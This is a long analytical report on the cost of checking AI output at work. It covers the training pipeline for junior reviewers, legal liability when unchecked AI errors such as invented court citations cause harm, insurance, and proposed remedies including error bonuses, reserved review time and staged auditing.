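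A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how slowly the damage would appear. Suppose a profession has 100 reviewers, each of whom trains for ten years and then reviews for 25, so four retire every year and four newly trained juniors replace them. If firms halve their intake of juniors, the number of reviewers stays at 100 for a decade, then falls by two a year until it reaches 50. If firms restore the old intake as soon as they notice the fall, the number keeps falling for another ten years, to about 80, because the new juniors have to train first. Meanwhile, there may be far more AI output to review.

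Firms have little reason to prevent this on their own. A firm that trains a junior pays for her mistakes and her supervision, and then a competitor may hire her. Each firm would do better to hire reviewers whom others have trained, but that works only while enough firms train them.

The argument depends on three claims, that firms are hiring fewer beginners, that routine work turns beginners into experts, and that nothing else replaces that work as training. Employment data can test only the first.

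### Are young workers losing their place?

In the United States, young workers seem to be losing ground in the jobs that AI can do most of. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers, and the paper found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

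The 19 percent is measured relative to less exposed peers, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and the peers' grew to 110, the exposed group's would be about 89. The gap has widened from 16 percent in the November 2025 version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), after allowing for shocks to individual firms. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work rather than helping people do it, and the result held when the researchers left out technology firms. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK.

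These figures show that young people's employment has been correlated with their occupations' exposure to AI, but they don't establish how much of the gap AI caused. Brookings, an American research institute, says research on AI and the labour market is still at an early stage.

The American pattern of fewer beginners and as many experienced workers as before is what the Missing Junior Loop would predict at this stage. It doesn't show that checkers will become scarce, because the people firms didn't hire in 2024 would have become senior reviewers only in the 2030s. Job counts also don't measure how much juniors learn. A junior who has a job but delegates everything, like the developers who scored 39 percent, may be no better prepared than one who was never hired.

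### Could AI teach people to check?

People have worried about earlier tools too. Margondai and colleagues point to meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving skills. But they say generative AI might be different because it can take over the reasoning as well as the calculation, whereas a calculator leaves the person to decide what to calculate. They regard the question as open.

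How people use AI when they practise seems to matter a great deal. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school students. A plain GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. A version that guided students instead of giving them answers avoided part of the harm, according to Liu and colleagues. In another trial in the review, with 968 participants, people practised empathic communication themselves while the AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large effect.

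In that second trial, the person did the work and the AI checked it, the reverse of the usual office arrangement. A junior could learn in the same way by writing a briefing herself and then asking the AI to criticise it. This would take longer than starting from an AI draft, but she would practise checking by deciding whether she agreed with the criticism.

Catalini and colleagues suggest replacing routine work with "synthetic practice", AI-driven simulations that shorten the time needed to master a skill. For learning to check, simulations have an advantage over real work because they can contain more errors. If 2 percent of real drafts have a serious mistake, a trainee who reads a hundred of them will see about two. A hundred practice drafts could include 30, with immediate feedback on each.

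Such practice works best where somebody knows the right answer, but Catalini and colleagues' own model implies that AI is likely to take over tasks with a measurable answer. Trainees could still practise judgment on old cases whose outcomes are known, such as a negotiation that succeeded or failed years ago, though a single outcome is an unreliable guide to whether the decision was wise.

### What pilots practise

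Airlines have used automation for decades, and regulators require their pilots to pass recurring checks, mostly in simulators, in which they fly by hand and deal with engine failures and other emergencies. Proposals that people should regularly work without AI are usually modeled on these checks.

Research on which skills pilots lose to automation is mixed. Margondai and colleagues describe 2014 work by Casner and others, which found that automation leaves manual flying skills largely intact but weakens pilots' situational awareness, their diagnosis of failures and their decisions about what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to the letters, cite a study in which heavy automation did reduce manual skill. Neither account shows how much scheduled practice contributes.

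If Casner's finding is right, hand-flying exercises mainly maintain the skill that was least likely to fade. The skills that did fade are also more like those needed to check AI output, which consists largely of noticing that something is wrong and working out why. An office that copied aviation would therefore do better to practise finding and diagnosing errors than to hold a day of writing without AI.

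### Who pays for the practice

Airlines generally pay for their pilots' simulator sessions. Regulators require every airline to check its pilots this way, so none gains an advantage by skipping the checks. Most office workers have no equivalent requirement.

For colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. Practice on real examinations would put part of the burden on patients. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found an adenoma in 44.7 percent of patients with AI and 36.7 percent without it. At those rates, doctors working without AI would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients in every hundred, though many of the extra finds are small. In a trial at Zhou's own hospital, AI made no significant difference. If that result holds, patients would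 lose little when doctors work without it. Simulation would avoid the problem but take up doctors' time, which the hospital pays for.

The direct loss to an employer from having workers practice without AI can be modest. If a developer produces 1.5 times as much with AI, working by hand one day in ten lowers her output by about 3 percent. If AI makes her five times as productive, the same day lowers it by 8 percent, so the loss grows as AI improves. Practice also hurts the worker if her employer measures her use of AI or counts her pull requests, because a day without AI lowers her numbers.

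Clients used to pay for much of the training in some professions. A law firm could bill for the hours a junior spent on routine documents, and the junior learned by doing the work. Clients who know AI can do that work in minutes are unlikely to keep paying for it, so the firm has to pay for the training itself, charge more for senior lawyers' time or train fewer people. Juniors could also pay by accepting lower wages or buying their own courses, which favours those who can afford it.

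Each firm benefits from reviewers that other firms have trained, so Catalini and colleagues want governments to speed up access to synthetic practice. They treat the tools and reference data for checking AI as public goods, which markets undersupply. A regulator could instead require every firm to provide practice, as in aviation, but it would first have to decide which skills an accountant or a programmer still needs.

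## Who is liable when an unchecked error gets through?

Suppose the assistant with the supplier briefing works for a consulting firm, which includes the briefing in a client report. The AI system has overstated the supplier's revenue, making a slow year look like a very good one. She doesn't check the figure, and a partner signs the report without opening the supplier's accounts. On the firm's advice, the client demands a large discount. The supplier can't afford it and lets the contract lapse, and the client pays €200,000 more to buy the same parts elsewhere.

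The client could try to recover that money from the firm, the assistant, the partner or the company that provides the AI system. The details vary by country. This example mostly follows English law, which makes it fairly easy to sue the firm and very hard to sue the AI company.

### The firm

The client has a contract with the firm, and English law requires a business that sells a service to carry it out with reasonable care and skill. The client must show that it would have acted differently if the revenue figure had been right, but not which employee made the mistake. A court may reduce the damages if the client was careless too. Many consultants also cap their liability in the contract. With a cap of €50,000, the client would bear the other €150,000.

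People who have no contract with the employer, such as a patient or a passer-by, often rely on *vicarious liability*, an employer's legal responsibility for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Drafting a briefing with the firm's AI tool is clearly part of the assistant's work. A court would probably reach the same conclusion if she had used a chatbot that the firm had banned, because she would still have been doing her job.

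A firm is vicariously liable only if an employee has done something wrong, but it can also be negligent itself, for example if it hands out an AI tool without training or sets a workload that leaves no time for checks. If an employee had ten minutes to check the output and did everything a careful person could in that time, the fault may lie with whoever set the limit.

When an AI system deals with customers directly, no employee is there to check its answers first. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Another page of the site correctly said that he couldn't. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal rejected this, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot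 accurate, and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. It also saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the website against another.

Most disputes between businesses never reach a court. Deloitte Australia corrected a report for the federal government and repaid the last instalment of its fee after an academic found invented references and a made-up quotation attributed to a judge in it. The firm said the errors didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations. A partial refund doesn't compensate a client who has already acted on a wrong figure.

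### The assistant and the partner

In principle, English law lets an employer that has paid for an employee's carelessness recover the money from the employee. The House of Lords allowed this in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), where a lorry driver had injured a colleague. Insurers later agreed not to make such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. German labour courts limit the employee's liability directly. Employees pay nothing for slight negligence, part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually all of it for gross negligence.

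The client could also sue an individual, but for a purely financial loss it would have to show that the person had personally taken responsibility for the advice. That would be hard to show for the assistant, because the client has probably never heard of her. The partner who signed the advice is at greater risk of being held liable. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the Court of Appeal held an employed surveyor personally liable to a house buyer for a careless valuation he had signed. His employer had gone bankrupt, so the buyer had nobody else to sue.

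### The AI company

AI companies usually disclaim responsibility for accuracy in their contracts. In its 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. For users outside Europe, it capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was higher. A firm on similar terms that paid $360 for a year's subscription could recover at most $360 of its loss. Several AI companies do promise business customers protection against copyright claims over AI output, but they rarely accept liability for inaccurate output.

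English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a company's standard terms, though many AI companies choose American law for their contracts. Warnings can also defeat claims by people who never agreed to the terms. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist who received the answer had quickly established that it was false.

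Most of the loss from the wrong revenue figure therefore falls on the firm and, above any cap, on the client, while the AI company loses almost nothing.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have dealt with unchecked AI output most often when lawyers cite cases that don't exist. Anyone can look up a citation, and judges can punish lawyers who mislead them. These rulings concern lawyers' duties to the court rather than compensation for clients, but they are the best evidence of how judges divide responsibility among a drafter, a signer and a firm.

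The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. One lawyer used ChatGPT to research the brief, and a colleague signed it without reading the cases, several of which ChatGPT had made up. In 2023 the judge sanctioned both lawyers, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The lawyers and their firm shared responsibility for the $5,000 penalty.

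Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, has since collected such rulings in a database. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says he includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database doesn't cover fake citations that nobody noticed.

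The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI systems, and he also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks, because he often finds decisions late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the added cases were decided before October.

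Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the 1,492 American entries in October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. The median sum of money, where an entry gave one, was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000. These sums include both penalties and the other side's legal fees.

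British figures are lower. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October. *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a narrower search of published judgments from 2026 that also counted other problems with AI tools. In one of these cases, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI system had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

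### Do supervisors and firms answer too?

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court ruled on two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister had cited five non-existent cases for a homeless client. She denied using AI to draft the document, and the court didn't decide whether she had. In the other, a client with an £89.4 million claim had researched the law himself with AI tools, and his solicitor submitted the research to the court without checking it. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that didn't exist, and one fake ruling was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.

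The judges held that the duty to check AI research against authoritative sources also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. They compared using such research to relying on a trainee's work. They referred both solicitors to their regulator. The solicitor in the housing case ran an overstretched charity and hadn't used AI himself, but he had responded inadequately when the other side told him that the cases were fake. A paralegal who had followed his instructions was "not at fault in any way". The judges also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent misuse, and said that judges would ask at future hearings whether they had.

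In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, considered briefs that unlicensed law graduates had written for an immigration firm. No licensed lawyer had read the cases they cited, two of which didn't exist. The two lawyers in the case said that the firm prohibited AI and required the writers to check their citations. The judges called the ban irrelevant because a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false citation, whoever or whatever produced it.

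The court fined each lawyer $2,500, suspended both from practising before it for six months, and required every lawyer at the firm to certify for two years whether they had used AI and that the citations were real. Much of the punishment was for the lawyers' insistence that the fake cases were typing errors, and the judges said a prompt admission might have led to a lighter one. The government's lawyers hadn't pointed out the fake cases in their reply, so the court had to check the citations itself.

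The judges also warned that invented cases may be less dangerous than real ones that an AI system misdescribes. A database search shows that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. The judges cited 2024 tests in which two AI tools made for lawyers gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17 and 33 percent of questions, and noted that the tools may have improved since.

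In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a judge in the Northern District of California sanctioned the owner of a small firm for failing to supervise an associate, who had filed a letter citing a non-existent case after using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters. The owner had neither written nor signed the letter, but it named him as one of the client's lawyers. He told the judge that he had read the accuracy disclaimer, but that a salesperson had said there was "no way" the tool could invent material. The judge ordered him to take four hours of training and pay $1,001, just over the level at which California lawyers must report a sanction to the state bar, and barred the firm from paying it for him.

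Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that sanctions mainly for poor supervision appear to be rare. One reason may be that many of the firms involved have nobody to supervise. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, analysed 114 cases involving lawyers and found that half of the 129 firms were solo practices and another 39.5 percent had 2 to 25 lawyers.

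The outcomes show how unevenly responsibility can fall within a team:

| Case | Person who prepared the material | Signer or supervisor | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ayinde*, housing case | Trainee barrister paid £2,000; referred to regulator | Solicitor referred to regulator | Law centre paid £2,000 |
| *LNU v. Blanche* | Unlicensed writers not sanctioned | Two lawyers fined $2,500 each and suspended | All its lawyers must certify filings for two years |
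| *Hill v. Workday* | Associate sanctioned earlier | Owner paid $1,001 and took training | Must circulate the orders and training materials |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) | Lawyer reprimanded and removed from the case | Supervising partner reprimanded and removed from the case | Not sanctioned |

The firm in *Johnson v. Dunn* was large and had AI policies and training, and the judge found that it had acted reasonably. But its policies didn't protect the partner, who had checked very little of what his team filed. In *Mattox*, another 2025 case, a court in Oklahoma sanctioned three supervising lawyers and counted the firm's lack of an AI policy against it, according to a California judge's summary.

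Lack of time rarely helps a lawyer who lets an error through. The California judge cited the case of an Indiana lawyer who was sanctioned even though he said he hadn't had time to review a paralegal's draft carefully. A Delaware judge was more lenient with one lawyer. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but only two had to pay $3,000. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for it.

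Some courts now make careless lawyers pay the people who caught their errors. A federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The same judge had earlier imposed sanctions that ended the case. Ending a case this way can hurt the client, who then has to sue the lawyer to recover anything.

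Clients can also lose their lawyers partway through a case. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a fee dispute in Mississippi, both sides filed invented citations. The judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe.

### Discipline and dismissal

An employee who lets an AI error through rarely has to pay the client, but she may lose her job. In 2025 the law firm Goldberg Segalla dismissed a partner whose use of ChatGPT on a case for the Chicago Housing Authority led to a filing that cited a non-existent ruling. The firm had banned AI for such work. Other lawyers at the firm had reviewed the filing without catching the error.

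That year the *Chicago Sun-Times* also published a summer reading list full of invented books. A freelancer had produced it with AI for King Features, a company that supplies newspapers with ready-made pages, and the newspaper printed it unchecked. King Features ended its relationship with the freelancer.

Senior people sometimes face consequences as well. A West Midlands Police report used to justify banning visiting football fans cited a match that never took place. In January 2026 the chief constable told MPs that the error came from Microsoft's Copilot. He had previously told them that the force didn't use AI. He retired within days, after wider criticism of the force's evidence.

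Some workers are disciplined for deliberately misusing AI rather than for missing its errors. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes a police officer who had Copilot write a victim's statement meant to secure the highest possible sentence. He did not check the statement, but it was what he had asked for. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian, the force took him off frontline duty.

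There are no reliable statistics on how often employers discipline people for AI errors. Employers have little reason to publicise these cases, so the known ones mostly involve courts, newspapers and the police.

### What new laws would change

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

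By requiring "authority", the Act addresses what Woods called a double bind, in which a person is responsible for a machine's output without real power to overrule it. The Act doesn't say how much time an overseer must have, although a regulator could reasonably count time as part of the necessary support. It provides for fines rather than compensation, though a breach might help an injured person show that an employer was negligent. These rules wouldn't help the client in the example, because a briefing on a supplier's finances isn't a high-risk use.

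The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. The new version expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can't use a disclaimer to avoid this liability, and a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what it owes the injured person. If a defective AI system recommends a dangerous dose and a hurried doctor approves it, the patient can still claim the full loss from the manufacturer.

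But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, and only individuals can claim. It excludes purely financial losses, property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes. The consulting client is a company that overpaid for parts, so it cannot claim under the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

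The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That description fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers better than it fits a wrong number that an employee copies into a report.

### Insurers

A consulting firm usually carries professional indemnity insurance, which pays for losses from careless advice. Many policies don't mention AI, so an insurer would probably treat the wrong revenue figure like any other mistake, but some insurers have started to exclude AI risks. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up wording that excludes almost any claim connected with the use of AI from professional and directors' liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced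 optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. General liability policies mostly cover injuries and property damage, so an exclusion like Berkley's matters more to a consulting firm than Verisk's.

Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy through the start-up Armilla that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. To price such a policy, insurers need to know how often the system is wrong, so they have a reason to ask for error records that few employers keep.

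Insurance exclusions can move the loss onto individuals. If a small firm's insurer refuses to pay and the firm can't cover €200,000, the client may sue the person who signed, as the house buyer did in *Merrett v Babb*. Solicitors in England and Wales have better protection, because their regulator sets the terms of their compulsory insurance and lists the only risks that insurers can exclude.

### Blaming the nearest human

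*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for a failure can fall on the person closest to a machine, even when that person had little control over what happened. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system and the organisations behind it at the operator's expense. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts concentrated on human error although the design of the systems had confused the operators.

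The rules on compensation partly work against this, because they direct the client to the firm instead of the assistant. But the firm can still discipline her. Suppose it requires her to draft every briefing with AI and expects ten a day, which leaves no time to check them. When the client complains, the firm can point to a policy that tells staff to verify all AI output, which she broke even though a partner who broke no policy set her workload. Ben Green's criticism of human oversight rules applies here too, because the policy gives the firm somebody to blame without giving her a realistic way to check the output.

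If she worked in England, an employment tribunal could ask whether the firm acted reasonably in dismissing her, and her workload and training would be relevant. In the United States, employers can dismiss most employees without giving a good reason.

A licensed professional in her position would be worse off. A solicitor or an American lawyer can't excuse an unread citation by saying the firm demanded speed, because the duty to the court is personal. The paralegal in *Ayinde* escaped blame because she had passed every question to her supervisor and done as he told her. The trainee barrister said nobody had checked her work, but her chambers disputed this. The judges considered her inexperience when they decided against contempt proceedings, and they asked the regulator to examine her supervision, but they still referred her for investigation.

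People can also shift the blame to a subordinate by lying. According to Vaquill, a Colorado lawyer who discovered fake citations in his own filing didn't tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it.

No court seems to have published a ruling yet on a worker whose employer required AI use and refused them time to check the output. Such a case would test whether a court shifts responsibility to the employer because of the instruction or treats it as another pressure that a careful professional should have resisted.

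### Who could have avoided the loss most cheaply?

Economists who study law often ask who could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, a test the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If this *cheapest cost avoider* bears the loss, they have a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The American judge Learned Hand had proposed a related test for negligence in 1947. Under his test, someone is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

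Checking the briefing easily passes Hand's test. A 12-minute check costs about €6 if the assistant's time costs €30 an hour. Even if only one unchecked briefing in 1,000 led to a loss of €200,000, the average loss would be €200 per briefing. Somebody should have checked it, and the question is who was best placed to make sure of that.

The mandate doesn't leave the assistant time to check her work. If it did and she skipped the check, she would be the obvious one to hold liable. Checking ten briefings a day would take her two extra hours, which she could get only by working unpaid or missing her target. The firm can give her those hours by lowering the target to eight or nine, and it also knows which figures its clients rely on, so it is the cheapest avoider in this case. The client could have looked up the supplier's revenue too, but it had no way of knowing which of the report's figures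 was doubtful, and it had paid the firm to do the research.

It makes more sense to hold the AI company liable for mistakes that affect many customers. Suppose a model misreads a certain type of chart in one of every 1,000 reports, customers use it for 10 million reports, and a fix would cost €1 million. If customers spent one minute checking each report for this mistake, they would spend about 167,000 hours, worth €5 million. Fixing the model is cheaper, but a company whose contracts limit its liability to a year's fees has little reason to do so beyond the fear of losing customers.

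If the AI company had to pay for every wrong figure, the assistant's firm would have less reason to check, although only the firm knows that a client is about to stake a contract on the number. The AI company would also have to charge careful customers more to cover the losses of careless ones. Calabresi's test therefore points toward dividing liability, with the AI company responsible for faults it could have found by testing and the firm responsible for checks that depend on how it uses the output. A court would find that line hard to draw because it would need evidence of how often the model fails and what a fix would have cost, and the AI company holds most of that evidence.

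Businesses can agree in their contracts how to divide the loss. The firm can offer to pay the AI company more for a higher liability cap, and the client can do the same with the firm. The assistant takes no part in either negotiation, and she may have accepted her job before the firm required anyone to use AI.

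## How can the cost of checking be reduced or shared differently?

Liability rules decide who pays after an error causes harm. Employers, open-source maintainers and regulators can also act earlier, by rewarding checks, reserving time for them or sending unchecked work back to whoever produced it. Most of these remedies are still proposals. Open-source projects and the state of Utah have adopted a few, but there are few measurements of how well they work.

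### Rewarding people who find errors

Fahn and Li argue that employers get too little checking because they don't reward it. A manager sees the report an employee delivers, but not the hour she spent finding out that a figure in it was wrong. Managers used to be able to roughly judge effort from a report's length and polish, but AI can now produce both with almost no work from the employee. Fahn and Li want firms to count catching a subtle error, or challenging a plausible but wrong conclusion, toward promotion.

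In *The Verification Shift* (2026), from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, Fahn and his colleague Jie Gong apply this reasoning to reviewers. They argue that reviewers tend to approve work by routine when their employer mainly rewards speed, and check less carefully when they face no consequences for errors. They recommend giving the job to experienced staff and holding reviewers accountable when a missed error later causes rework, a client complaint or a failed audit. Both articles offer arguments rather than data.

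Lijo's model of checking suggests that a small reward for finding errors could save a lot of time. In the earlier example, a worker who bears a tenth of the downstream cost doesn't check at all when 10 percent of AI drafts contain an error. If her employer pays a bonus worth 50 minutes' wages for every error she finds, she checks each draft for about three and a half minutes and finds half of the errors. The bonuses cost the employer about 2.5 minutes' wages per draft, and the total time everyone spends on a draft falls from 60 minutes to 34.

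A bonus for finding errors would reward workers for leaving easy mistakes in their own drafts, so it would be safer to pay it to someone who didn't produce the drafts. Firms would also find it hard to tell good reviewers from bad ones. If a reviewer reads 200 drafts a year and 2 percent contain a serious error, a careful reviewer might find four and a careless one two, and that difference could easily be luck. If the firm also planted 50 known errors a year, the careful reviewer would catch about 47 of them and the careless one about 25. Airports already test screeners in a similar way by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The employer would pay for preparing the errors, the time reviewers spend on them, and making sure none reaches a client.

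Fahn and Li also recommend moving checks earlier, by agreeing on specifications and tests before anyone generates the work. They warn that firms that change neither the process nor the rewards will drift toward work that is easy to measure, leaving narrower jobs with less room for judgment.

### Reserving reviewers' time

He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as output, because the company with the doubling target had not. To keep commenting on the same share of pull requests as before, its reviewers would have had to comment on almost twice as many (about 121 for every 65 they did comment on). The number of reviewers grew about as fast as the number of developers, so if each review took the same time and reviewers worked the same hours, they could have kept to the old standard only if output per developer had not increased. The company had to choose between more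 review hours, a lower target and less review, and it ended up with less review.

A company can decide openly and in advance which changes may go out without human review. It might exempt wording changes on an internal help page but never changes to the code that handles payments. He and colleagues add that companies should monitor which code people no longer review, since a rule that looked sensible at first may gradually leave whole parts of a product unread.

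Companies could also exempt older projects from the output target. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in projects created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Reviewers told Newman and colleagues that AI more often misses important context in old code. Exempting older projects would therefore give up little output and remove some of the hardest reviewing.

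Newman and colleagues also asked developers which remedies, other than AI review, they had used or seen used, and which two of those had helped most:

| Remedy | Used it or saw it used | Ranked it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent behind a change | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
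| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| The system blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Training or sessions to share knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

Developers could choose only remedies they had seen, so the last column understates the rare ones. Most of those who had seen training ranked it in their top two, compared with about a third of those who had seen extra people or hours. However, people who had seen only one or two remedies had little to choose from, and the rankings are opinions about what helped, not measurements of errors caught.

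The two most popular remedies return work to the author. This takes her time, but she already knows what she asked the AI to do.

### Sending the work back

*AI Debt* proposes rules that would do this in any kind of office. One is a "definition of done", a software term for the conditions that work must meet before it counts as finished. For the supplier briefing, the conditions might be that every figure links to its source and that the sender has opened each link. The paper also proposes review gates, automated citation tests, a register of unchecked work and rights for recipients, but it does not test any of its proposals.

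A right to refuse poor AI-generated work could save recipients a lot of time. In BetterUp's survey, dealing with one piece of workslop took nearly two hours. If a manager recognised it in ten minutes and returned it, the sender would have to do the rest of the repair and would have a reason to check next time. This works only for faults the manager can see, so a polished briefing with a wrong revenue figure would still get through. The right would also help junior staff less, because they would have to refuse work from their own bosses. In the same survey, about 16 percent of workslop came from managers or others above the recipient.

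Open-source maintainers are freer to refuse contributions, because they have no obligation to review work from strangers. Hora (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 popular projects on GitHub and found 118 policies on AI use by contributors. Of these, 78 percent allow AI-assisted contributions, 51 percent require contributors to disclose AI use, and 74 percent require a person to take part in the contribution. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a larger study, found 281 policies, of which 48.8 percent require disclosure. The policies vary widely in what contributors have to disclose. The most common measures against low-quality AI submissions are closing pull requests aggressively, banning users and barring fully autonomous agents.

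GitHub has made it easier for maintainers to refuse pull requests. Since February 2026, they have been able to turn them off entirely or accept them only from collaborators, the people a project has already given access (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026) presented limits on pull requests as a further way to manage volume.

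Limits on outside contributions reduce the number of submissions, but they don't show which ones are safe. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that two well-known attacks on open-source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came through developer accounts that projects already trusted. Chiang argues that projects still lack review capacity and don't manage permissions carefully. Limits also shut out newcomers who would have sent good work.

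A refundable deposit would be more selective. In the earlier bug bounty example, a careless sender whose reports are right one time in a hundred earns an average of $5 per report from a $500 bounty. With a $50 deposit that the project keeps when a report is wrong, the sender would lose about $45 per report. A careful researcher who is right 80 percent of the time would still earn $390 per report. The forfeited deposits would also help pay the maintainers for their time. But a deposit could deter honest people who can't spare $50, and the project would need a fair way to settle disputes about which reports are wrong.

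Disclosing AI use takes the least effort but may not help much. One reviewer told Newman and colleagues that knowing how much of a change AI wrote completely alters how she reads it, while others found disclosures useless or said it was hard to label how much of a change was AI's work. The label also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. At the company with the doubling target, about 90 percent of pull requests carried an AI label by the end of the study, so reviewers could hardly use it to decide which ones to read closely. A note of what the author has checked would be more useful.

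Senders also have a reason to conceal AI use, since supervisors in the experiments described earlier trusted far fewer of the employees who had used it. A 2025 Italian law nevertheless requires professionals such as lawyers and accountants to tell clients which AI systems they use.

### Checking everything first, then a sample

Staged checking starts with a review of every output and relaxes as the system's record improves. Utah is trying it with Nolla Health, a company whose AI system prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician then reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends in October 2027.

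Even a perfect record in the early stages would leave some doubt. The second column below uses the rule for clean audits explained earlier, and the third shows how easily a rare fault could stay hidden:

| Cases in a row with no error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of such a run if the system errs once in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
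| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |

A perfect record in 100 cases is unlikely. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations. If the figure were exactly 96 percent, the chance of 100 agreements in a row would be under 2 percent. About four disagreements are more likely, which would be compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 9 percent. Some disagreements would be matters of taste, since two physicians can reasonably choose different creams.

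Physicians may also miss errors. If they caught only half of them, 100 reviews that found no errors would rule out only error rates above about 6 percent.

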